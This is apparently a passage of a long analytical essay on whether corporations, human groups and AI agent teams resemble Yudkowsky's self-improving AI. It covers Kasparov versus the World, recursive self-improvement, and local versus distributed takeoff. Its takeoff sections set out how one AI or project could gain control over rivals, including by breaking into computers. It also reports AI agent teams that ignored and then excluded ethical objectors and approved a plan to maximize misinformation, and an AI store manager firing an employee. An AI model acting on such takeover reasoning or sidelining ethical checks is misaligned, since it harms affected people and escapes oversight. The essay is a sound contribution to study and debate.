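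The 2008 formula ignores how long a result took, but a slow optimizer will achieve less if it faces a deadline or an opponent. Defining power as bits per unit of time would count speed directly. Rivals also lower a company's score by preventing it from getting what it otherwise would.

Optimization power is measured against a single preference ordering, which an incoherent corporation may not have. If a board's preferences were circular, like those of the three voters, its score would be undefined. In most companies, managers merely pursue somewhat different goals, which wastes effort and lowers the score but doesn't make it meaningless. Yudkowsky allowed for inconsistency in evolution and human beings, and it would be hard to justify treating corporations differently.

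The remaining differences concern generality, self-improvement and human staff. Generality is part of intelligence, and on this page Yudkowsky granted that corporations get it from their employees. Self-improvement determines how fast an optimizer's power grows, not how much it has now. Human staff limit what a company will aim at. Tobacco workers would refuse to help kill everyone, but their scruples did not stop the companies from selling cigarettes very effectively. Yudkowsky's list makes a good case that a corporation is less dangerous than the AI he had in mind, but much of that case rests on corporations being slow, divided and made up of humans.

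### When AI does the work

These safeguards depend on who does the work. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all human-level AIs. It could make as many copies of its best engineer, or of a whole successful team, as it could afford the computing power for. Copies of the chief executive could review every product and answer every customer. This would remove the obstacle that Yudkowsky identified in 2007, since a good company could reproduce almost exactly and selection could build on the results. Patel puts the chance that he is roughly right at only 25 percent.

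Copying also has a drawback. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that autonomous agents can produce scientific work much faster than people and on a larger scale, but can also share systematic errors. A thousand employees copied from one model would be more likely than a thousand people to all overlook the same fault.

By 2026 AI systems were managing small businesses, with mixed results. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, gave an AI agent a $21,000 budget to run a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent obtained permits and advertised for staff, while people made the coffee. In about a month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. The agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves and some canned tomatoes that were not used in any dish, apparently because it forgot its earlier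 orders.

The same startup's shop in San Francisco was also losing money in September, though its employees were satisfied, according to Schäfer in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Barmann (2026) reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the shop's AI manager had decided to fire one of them a month earlier. Another company, Skyfall AI, put its system in charge of three businesses it had bought. One increased its monthly revenue by 127.7 percent, but another was still 3 percent below its level at the time of purchase, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. Little can be concluded about how good the AI is without comparing these businesses to similar ones under human managers. But these cases do show that a company can hand over its management to AI while it still needs people for physical work,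 and that those people can refuse an order but no longer choose the strategy.

The best evidence about coherence and scruples comes from an experiment in which Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, the AIs had to give business advice in situations based on American enforcement cases. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were to write software that recommended news articles and software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

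With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers judged mainly by the principles Anthropic had published for its models. When human raters scored 74 of the business proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, single agents averaged 0.72 and teams 0.38. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped including the objectors. This weakens Yudkowsky's point about employees who might balk, because an objection restrains an organization only if the others need the objector, and a team of AI agents can often carry on without the agent that objects.

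Unlike the perfectly coordinated copies that Patel imagines, the teams lost information between agents, much as human companies do, Shen and colleagues found. In the news task, one agent wrote a fairly balanced ranking method, then approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation without mentioning the conflict. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly closed on the business and sepsis tasks (from 0.48 to 0.05 and from 0.15 to 0.01, respectively) but did not change on the news task. The OpenAI models they tested showed no consistent gap. Better models may therefore make better organizations, but testing a single agent can't establish that.

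AI may also change which organizations exist. Patel expects companies to grow much larger because copies of one mind can communicate so easily. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts the opposite. It argues that large firms existed because coordination was expensive, so once AI agents make it cheap, a small company can buy most of its work from competing agents in a market. Both predictions assume that the cost of coordination will fall, but they differ over whether it will fall further inside companies or between them.

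Companies will still face rivals and laws in either case, and competitors can often use the same models. But Yudkowsky's argument about outside pressure relied partly on what individual managers fear. An executive who had a competitor murdered would risk prison, while the company would get most of the benefit. An AI manager can't go to prison, and although a court can still fine its owners, they may know much less about what it has been doing than a human chief executive would.

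## Kasparov versus the World and the limits of large groups

In June 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov began a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. Microsoft ran the site. After each of Kasparov's moves, four teenage chess stars recommended replies and the public voted on what to play. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said that he had never put so much effort into a game.

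*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) uses the match to judge how much thinking a large group can do. The paper asks whether an AI that improves itself could outgrow everyone else, which depends partly on how well everyone else can work together. Yudkowsky thought the World Team had played far better than its best individual members would have. But by his count, its 5,000 voters had nearly 10^18 synapses, the connections between brain cells, and they still lost to Kasparov, who had roughly 10^14.

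His explanation was that people can't copy thoughts. A voter who understood one feature of the position couldn't transfer that state of mind to a hundred others, have each explore a variation, and merge what they found. She had to describe the feature in words, and every reader had to work it out again. A weak player also couldn't acquire a strong player's skill without years of study. Engineers have similar trouble when they connect many processors with slow links.

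This view is more favourable to groups than his Arbital page on corporations, where he said that a company could play Go only slightly better than its best player. When a team has a day for each move, the work of choosing a chess move is easier to divide than he suggested there, because different people can analyse different replies.

### How many people was Kasparov playing?

The figure of 5,000 brains exaggerates the opposition. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimated that 90 to 95 percent of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. The others gathered on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became the regular analysts. If those 20 did most of the useful thinking, Kasparov was outnumbered 20 to one, not 5,000 to one. He also had advisers and a chess computer, as did the World Team.

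Yudkowsky expected this objection. He agreed that most voters had little to contribute, but replied that human groups are usually like that. This is a fair point about how much of a crowd's brainpower goes to waste, but it is much weaker evidence about how well the people who did the analysis worked together.

Kasparov also had the advantage of reading the bulletin board during the game, so he could see his opponents' plans while they couldn't see his. Yudkowsky learned this only later and added a footnote saying this "weakens the degree of evidence substantially".

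In *Kasparov versus the World*, the physicist Michael Nielsen drew nearly the opposite lesson from the match, concluding that large groups can solve creative problems far beyond any member's reach. He gave much of the credit to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach who collected the best ideas from the bulletin board and from grandmasters in a public tree of moves and replies, which kept people from repeating each other's work. The team played her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, although other contributors were stronger players. An internet team that was organized differently had lost badly to Anatoly Karpov in 1996.

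A chess player in the comments thought "large" was the wrong word. He argued that only Krush and a few strong colleagues had mattered, and that the rest of the world had sensibly followed them. He would have bet on three grandmasters analysing together to beat Kasparov at one move a day, even if each was clearly weaker than Kasparov. Laboratory work on small groups fits his view. In 2006 the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave students a code-breaking puzzle in which letters stood for digits. Groups of three, four or five did better than the best of the same number of people working alone, but groups of five did no better than groups of three.

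The way the World Team lost doesn't clearly support either side. On move 58, an email failure delayed Krush's advice, and the voters chose a move that participants on the bulletin board knew would lose quickly. This was the kind of communication breakdown Yudkowsky had in mind. But later computer analysis showed that the game was already lost in theory. The team had made the fatal mistake on move 54, when it advanced a pawn on the advice of Krush and the bulletin board participants. Another coach, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended the queen move that would have saved the draw. Everyone could read his recommendation, but it is much harder to communicate a reason to trust a move than to communicate the move itself.

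### Later matches

One game is weak evidence, and other teams have done better. In *Chess Life* magazine, Sandler (2011) described six games that members of the website Chessgames.com played against strong opponents, two of them former world champions of correspondence chess. The team won three and drew three. It discussed its moves in private, and both sides could use chess programs. In the sixth game, the two leading choices for one move got 164 votes each, so the team probably had hundreds of active voters.

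Much bigger teams have had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat about 70,000 people in 2024 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). A year later, the world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, could only draw with more than 143,000 (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). That team had five coaches but nearly lost a piece on move five, when 35 percent of voters chose a blunder that fell 700 votes short of being played.

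Yudkowsky was therefore right that extra voters add very little. The match is much weaker evidence that a group can't equal an outstanding individual, since a well-organized group sometimes does. The Chessgames results also need some caution, because they reflect how well people used their computers as well as how well they worked together.

### Seven billion brains

Yudkowsky also applied the argument to the whole species. He thought humanity could use only a very small part of its total computing power on a given problem, so a machine with far less than that total might still compete. The total comes to nearly 10^26 operations per second, assuming seven billion people with 100 billion neurons each, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 signals per second. But most people aren't scientists, and most scientists aren't working on the problem in question. Those who are must sleep and do paperwork,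 and they use only part of their brains for the problem. Each of them also needed years of schooling that repeated everyone else's, whereas an AI could simply be copied. Bureaucracies also discard some of the useful work.

He gave no total, but such losses multiply quickly. Suppose one person in 1,000 does research, one researcher in 1,000 works on a given problem, each spends a quarter of the day on it, and a tenth of the brain takes part. The 10^26 operations then shrink to about 2 × 10^18, before any loss from talking or repeated work. These fractions are invented, and different ones would change the result by large factors.

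What remains may also be inefficient. By the same count, Kasparov's brain performs about 10^16 operations per second, yet the program Deep Rybka 3 played much better chess with 2.8 billion, less than a three-millionth as many. Yudkowsky concluded that a moderately well-funded project might be able to buy as much effective computing power as civilization applies to the problems that matter for AI.

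Not everything on his list is waste, however, because scientists need other people to grow food and build laboratories. Yudkowsky expected Hanson to ask why AIs wouldn't also have to spend most of their effort supporting themselves. He answered that an AI could earn money from simple jobs that took little of its computing power. But if many AIs could do those jobs, competition would drive down the pay. He replied that one AI would probably be well ahead of the others. That reply assumes a local takeoff, in which a single project rises to overwhelming capability, but the comparison with humanity was partly meant to make such a takeoff plausible.

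The calculation also concerns efficiency, not optimization power. It is relevant to how small a machine could overtake humanity, but it doesn't show that human institutions are weak. Yudkowsky didn't object to groups as such. He explained in a footnote that he was writing "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups.

### Scientists and startups

Yudkowsky's broader evidence came from science, which he thought scaled "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. There were vastly more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, but he saw no sign that the world had changed more in the later period. An extra decade seemed to contribute much more than extra people. He also wondered why a ten-person startup often appears to be about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. His "hero theory" was that an organization lets only one to five people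 be important, and everyone else senses that the positions are taken. He admitted that the mechanism wasn't overwhelmingly plausible and that this kind of sociology wasn't really his field.

Whether this pattern would hold for AIs depends on its cause. If problems are getting harder, or each discovery has to wait for the one before, a thousand AIs doing research would run into the same limits as a thousand people. If the cause is stubborn professors, status and badly run funding agencies, AIs might avoid those limits. Yudkowsky favoured the second kind of explanation.

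The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the pattern in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This supports Yudkowsky's observation, but not his preferred explanation. As their title suggests, the economists attributed the decline to the problems themselves, and he had accepted that this might be true of the chipmaker Intel. Counts of researchers and rates of growth can't separate harder problems from worse organization. (The decline also depends on measuring progress in percentages. The later researchers added far more transistors to each chip than the earlier ones did.)

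There is some evidence for his remark about startups. In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans compared more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Small teams more often introduced ideas that displaced earlier work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. But this doesn't show that small teams are better overall, because new ideas also have to be developed.

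### Teams of AI agents

Much of Yudkowsky's case applies only to humans. If the World Team had consisted of AIs, he wrote, they could have copied chess skill from one member to another. By this argument, anything that can copy and share skill easily has the advantage, whether it is many AI copies working together or one large mind.

Current AI agents meet half of this condition. Agents that run on the same model have the same skills, so no one has to train them separately. But they usually communicate by writing messages, much as the World Team did.

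The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and design, and gave the teams no more computing effort in total than the single agents. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams' average scores were than a single agent's:

| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
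|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line computer tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In the financial tasks, agents could look into different sources at the same time, whereas in Minecraft each step depended on the last. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made it. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and used up its budget on messages. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Models have improved a lot since, so that threshold may have changed, and the two tests on software and command-line work used only 20 problems each.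 Still, the contrast between finance and Minecraft is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, come closest to testing Yudkowsky's point about speech. They gave single agents and teams questions that require linking several facts, and allowed both the same number of "thinking tokens", the units of text a model produces while reasoning. The single agent came first or statistically tied for first at every token budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

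They explained this with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that one agent has read and thought, and M a message written from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that two things share. Summarizing what an agent knows can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An agent that makes perfect use of C should therefore do at least as well as one that sees only M.

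Real agents don't make perfect use of a long text, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a single agent loses track of what it has read. The theorem also doesn't account for the work of thinking. A large number already determines its prime factors, so a message that lists them adds no information, but it may save the reader days of calculation. An expert's note to a colleague is often valuable for the same reason.

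Reported successes need careful reading because teams often use more computing power than single agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites a team of Claude agents that beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal research test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens. *PACE* (2026) adds that several agents make several attempts, which helps even if they don't communicate. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team had no clear advantage over one agent at the same number of model calls. With two to three times the computing power, the team only tied, at a success rate of 73.9 percent.

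Other results from the same autumn favor teams. *AutoSwarm* (2026) reports that an automated system for dividing up and checking work raised pass rates on long command-line tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), about a search in theoretical physics, has the most useful design for judging communication. A team that shared its findings outperformed isolated agents with the same instructions, tools and quota. In one run, eight of 18 agents set a new record at some point, but only two ever found anything at least half as good as the team's best result. Because the agents could build on one another's discoveries, it did no harm that most contributed little at the end.

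Organization matters for AIs as it did for the World Team. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that the time a team saved depended on how well the lead agent divided the work, not on how many agents ran at once. In *SoL-Pi* (2026), systems had two hours to reduce the number of machine cycles a piece of code took. One agent reached 1,333 cycles for $39. A coordinator with 20 ordinary workers reached only 1,366 for $82, but with 20 better-equipped workers it reached 1,127 for $60. Each system ran only once, so the exact gaps mean little.

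The single agent was the sensible choice for a buyer with $39, but a buyer who cared only about getting the fastest code within two hours would have paid for the better team. The second case is the relevant one for judging how powerful a group of AIs could become, because the group's owner can add skilled workers by paying for computing time, while Kasparov's opponents would have had to spend years training them.

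## The self-improving AI

With more computing time, the owner of an AI team can run more workers, but the new workers are no better than the model they run on. In "Optimization and the Singularity", a June 2008 post, Yudkowsky discussed an AI that could also improve the model, including the parts that do the improving. He argued that such an AI would break with the whole earlier history of optimization, so past growth in biology or the economy was a poor guide to how fast it would progress.

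### The protected level

The argument builds on Yudkowsky's distinction between the object level, which is what an optimizer produces (cats, in the case of evolution), and the meta level, which is how the optimizer works. Before humans existed, the object level changed enormously while the meta level rarely changed.

Animal brains made little difference to this pattern. A cat learns throughout its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies, and a beaver can build dams but could never work out how to build a hive. Human brains can design almost anything, and because people talk and write, their discoveries accumulate. People have therefore improved their tools very quickly, but their brains still have the same parts as those of the first farmers.

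Yudkowsky compared the brain to an interpreter, the software that carries out a program's instructions. The program can produce endless new material while the interpreter stays the same, and he called such an unchanging layer "protected". Whoever discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, could not rewire his own brain to obey it. Yudkowsky pictured a search that leaps from island to island and keeps finding better ones, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs". He counted writing and science as rare improvements to the meta level because they do affect how people think, but he thought their effect on the brain was shallow, since no known training turns an ordinary person into Einstein.

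An AI that understood its own source code could rewrite the parts of itself that do the optimizing. This is recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the abilities it uses to make further improvements. Some underlying layer would stay fixed, at first the machine code and ultimately the laws of physics, but those layers don't do any optimizing. Yudkowsky didn't expect every AI to manage this, since a weak one would get nowhere, much like a chimpanzee trying to redesign its own brain.

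### Constant, proportional and diminishing gains

Suppose a system starts with an ability of 100 points and is improved in rounds. An outside designer whose skill never changes might add 10 points each round. If the system redesigns itself instead, it might gain 10 percent of its current ability each round. But if it uses up the easiest improvements first, each gain might be only four-fifths of the one before.

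| Source of improvement | After 1 round | After 2 | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside designer, constant gains | 110 | 120 | 200 | 400 |
| Itself, gains proportional to ability | 110 | 121 | 259 | 1,745 |
| Itself, diminishing gains | 110 | 118 | 145 | 150 |

After two rounds, the three systems are still hard to tell apart. After 30, the system with proportional gains is more than four times as capable as the one with an outside designer, while the system with diminishing gains has almost stopped improving, close to its limit of 150 points.

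The economist Bryan Caplan thought diminishing gains were the realistic case. Writing for Econlib (2013), he pointed out that people with high IQs don't keep getting smarter, even if they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. His first observation fits Yudkowsky's theory quite well, because those people can't rewrite their brains. The second is probably true, but as one of his readers replied, it doesn't show where the levelling off will happen. If each gain in the example were 99 percent of the one before, the limit would be 1,100 points.

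Yudkowsky answered this kind of worry with an argument from human evolution. Natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and each step towards the human brain did not seem to take exponentially longer than the last. This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns up to the human level, but much weaker evidence about what happens above that level or about improvements an engineer makes deliberately.

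He called the argument "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions, and said that an AI rewriting its own code would not really be like Earth's history folded in on itself. He also admitted that he chose his analogies based on other beliefs, which he had not yet explained. The post therefore gives a reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate from past growth, but it contains no forecast that anyone could check.

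Proportional gains can also be slow. A savings account grows in proportion to its size, and so, roughly, does the world economy. In his 2013 report on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky noted that "exponential" doesn't mean "fast", giving the example of productivity growing by 0.75 percent a year. At that rate, productivity would take about 93 years to double.

The report used the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942, to show how much the length of a round matters. The important number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. (In the table, k is the ratio of each gain to the one before: 1.1 for proportional gains and 0.8 for diminishing ones.) The reactor's k was 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same k but no delayed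 neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

An AI that must wait for someone to build a chip factory is like the slow reactor. One that can rewrite its software overnight, or break into other people's computers, is more like the fast one. Yudkowsky stressed that uranium isn't intelligent and that he was only starting with a simple process. The comparison still separates two easily confused questions, whether each improvement leads to more and how long each round takes.

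### Self-improvement by one system or many

The improving system described so far need not be a single AI. The proportional row of the table could equally describe a company, or a thousand laboratories that use one another's results. Such a group rewrites itself even though no member does. For example, one laboratory's software helps a second design chips, the second's chips help a third train models, and those models improve the first one's software.

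The June 2008 post barely discusses this. The original text, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), adds that a self-improving AI would not have to cooperate with large societies of equally able beings with different goals, "but that's a separate topic". The later book version, available at Read the Sequences, omits this sentence. Hanson immediately pointed out that Yudkowsky had so far said nothing about how unequally the gains from such a transition would be distributed.

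Suppose two rival projects each improve by 10 percent a month and one starts a month earlier. The leader stays exactly 10 percent ahead, however long this continues. Proportional gains alone therefore don't increase anyone's relative lead, and the missing argument would need to include something else that does.

Now suppose that a more able system also works faster, so that a system with twice the ability needs only half as long for each round. The leader's ability then follows the formula

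ability = 1,100 ÷ (11 − months since it started)

which would become infinite after 11 months, so in reality some limit must stop it sooner. After five months the leader is 17 percent ahead of its rival. After ten months it is twice as able, and three or four weeks later it is 11 times as able. It is still only a month ahead on the calendar. But if the rival can copy each improvement as soon as the leader makes it, the advantage disappears. A local takeoff therefore depends on strong feedback *and* on improvements that stay where somebody made them. Hanson doubted both.

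### Hanson's objections

Hanson had estimated how fast the economy would grow after the next great innovation from how it had responded to earlier ones. Yudkowsky thought it made no sense to give the same estimate for a self-improving AI and for a set of drugs that each added five IQ points. He could believe that the economy would double every seven years or so after the drugs, because they would only slightly affect the protected level, but he saw no such limit on the AI.

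Hanson replied that if changes to the meta level mattered most, as this theory held, the largest jumps in growth in history should have accompanied them. But the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth by similar factors, whereas Yudkowsky's theory implied that the arrival of humans should have raised it by far the most. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and it did little for crops. Hanson guessed that industry grew out of networks of specialists, which an economy could support only once it was large and dense enough. He added that an AI able to change its own meta level might lack the wisdom to change it usefully.

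Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was overinterpreting him, and that it hadn't occurred to him to count farming as a major innovation. He thought this showed how the optimization viewpoint differs from the economic one. On reflection, he granted that farming could have fed back to the meta level, because it supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, who could do more optimizing in total even if poor food made each of them slightly worse at it. This is a large concession, because if a larger population counts as more optimization, a society can become more powerful without any change in individual brains.

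The debate resumed in November 2008, when Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly "take over the world". Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without having displaced much of anything.

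Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones to be effective, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He doubted that showing Engelbart a modern computer would have changed much. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to overtake the world if self-improving tools hadn't allowed a small human team to do so.

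Hanson also listed conditions that affect the size of the best competitor's lead. A lead grows if past success makes future success easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if information leaks, because others copy the best design. It also shrinks if competitors need inputs from one another, because a winner's gains then also go to its suppliers. Farming and industry had produced much less extreme winners than some earlier transitions, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

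Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list and added several. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought recursivity and the advantage of past success explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also thought AI projects with different values would share less with each other than Engelbart did with fellow scientists, especially if they believed that whoever finished first would win everything. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

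Engelbart's case can't settle this, because his tools left the protected level intact. They helped people write, share and find documents, but each new idea still had to come from a human brain. His failure is good evidence that a loop with people in it can be slow, but much weaker evidence about a loop without them. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to dismiss, because an AI that can change any line of its own code still has to discover which changes help, and that may take thousands of experiments.

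### The 2013 report on local and distributed takeoff

By 2013 Yudkowsky treated the number of systems as a separate question. He compared countries with species. He asked why, if knowledge builds on knowledge, the leading country hasn't left the others far behind, and answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia by 3 percent, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. But chimpanzees could not adopt the genes that were improving human brains, so they fell further behind.

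He then described two extreme cases:

| | Local takeoff | Distributed takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | So different that one AI can hardly use another's improvements | Similar enough for AIs to exchange code and learned content |
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Discoveries | Projects keep most of them secret | Projects gain more by selling them |
| Main source of an AI's progress | Its own work | Other AIs and published research |
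| Effect of more hardware | One AI grows and remains a coherent whole | A large AI splits into parts with their own goals |
| Leads | A late jump turns a lead of days into control over rivals | Those behind catch up cheaply |

These features need not go together. There could be only a few projects, for example, whose discoveries nevertheless leak within weeks.

Yudkowsky leaned toward the local case, mainly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh the other conditions. He illustrated this with a trick he considered implausible, which gives its discoverer superintelligence and molecular manufacturing within five seconds. No rival would be likely to find the trick in the same five seconds, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it. This reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends on the size of the returns, which the report presents as an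 open problem.

A smaller reason was the variety of AI designs at the time. Yudkowsky partly conceded this point to Hanson, who expected successful methods to displace most of the others. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to publish their code, which helped persuade Yudkowsky that a distributed takeoff was "not completely unthinkable".

The report's wording is broader than his expectations. His footnote about writing "agency" to include well-coordinated groups adds that he did so "rather than assuming a singular intelligence". Firms appear a few pages later in his list of rational agencies, beside individuals and machine intelligences. He also asked whether one AI *or* a global population of AIs could reach the point where improvement sustains itself. Yet he acknowledged that he usually wrote in the singular about whatever would take off. So the theory in the report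 covers a self-improving organization, and the focus on one AI is a separate judgment about what would probably happen. (The institute also had practical motives for that focus.)

Yudkowsky did not think a distributed takeoff would necessarily be safer than a local one. AIs could exchange improvements, but a new algorithm can't be installed in a human brain. He compared people to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment, which can stay poor indefinitely while other countries trade. However, a distributed takeoff could turn out partly good, whereas in a local one the winner's goals decide everything. He wrote that if one in a million cooperating AIs cared about people, a millionth of the universe would go to things people value, which is still an enormous amount.

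### AI research in late 2026

AI now does part of the work of improving AI. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks at the company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate of improvement on Anthropic's version of a general capability index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

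Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the estimate falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

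A doubling of progress probably requires much more than a doubling of research work. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, explained why. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, started from the fact that a model's capabilities depend on better methods as well as on more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, then

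speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour × speed-up in experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays fixed, researchers have to work four times as fast to double the rate of discovery, and nine times as fast to triple it. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough guess was a tenfold speed-up in labour, close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff had informally reported.

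This arithmetic partly supports both sides of the old debate. A tenfold speed-up in research labour is far beyond anything Engelbart's tools achieved. But if it only doubles the rate of progress, experiments and harder problems are limiting the gain, and Anthropic has to buy the chips for those experiments from other companies. That is the kind of interdependence Hanson had in mind. Progress will keep accelerating only if each generation of AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems get harder, as in the proportional row of the table.

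METR's result may also have a more ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024) observed that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced "reasoning" models, which learn through trial and error to work through problems at length. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, so perhaps it benefited from the same training method a year later. METR's estimate that AI is responsible for most of the *current* acceleration may still be right, but METR's reasons are redacted, so an outsider can't rule this explanation out.

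In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next systems.

"Recursive self-improvement" has a looser meaning here than it had in 2008. Yudkowsky's AI rewrote itself without anyone else's involvement. At Google DeepMind, and apparently at Anthropic too, the whole company, including its researchers, AI agents and chips, produces a new model, which then helps with the work. The human brains in this loop are still protected from redesign, but they do a shrinking share of the work. Yudkowsky's footnote about "agencies" describes such a company better than his usual references to a single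 AI.

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, the "log-perplexity" of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. This is the average of −log(probability), using the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. (The 2008 formula for optimization power uses the same logarithm, but to measure steering rather than prediction.) In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

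The cause may again be mundane. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger basic models, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. The user called this the "null hypothesis to beat", which seems fair, since the timing fits and it requires no self-improvement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve in reply to OpenAI's. He pointed out that the number leaves out everything a model learns in the later stage of training, when it practises solving problems and writing code. A sevenfold change in the curve therefore doesn't mean that the rate at which models become more capable has changed sevenfold.

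The most dramatic forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's report that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that by November below 4 percent. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

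This forecast doesn't depend entirely on ever-faster growth. When Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, they still predicted the milestone by the end of 2027. Their main model, which lets automation speed up further automation, gave February 2027 once they fitted it to the 1.7 figure. But one report changed these forecasts a lot, and its crucial evidence is not public. If Anthropic's acceleration was mostly a delayed version of OpenAI's, a straight line through the past year could be misleading too.

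### How close the leading laboratories are

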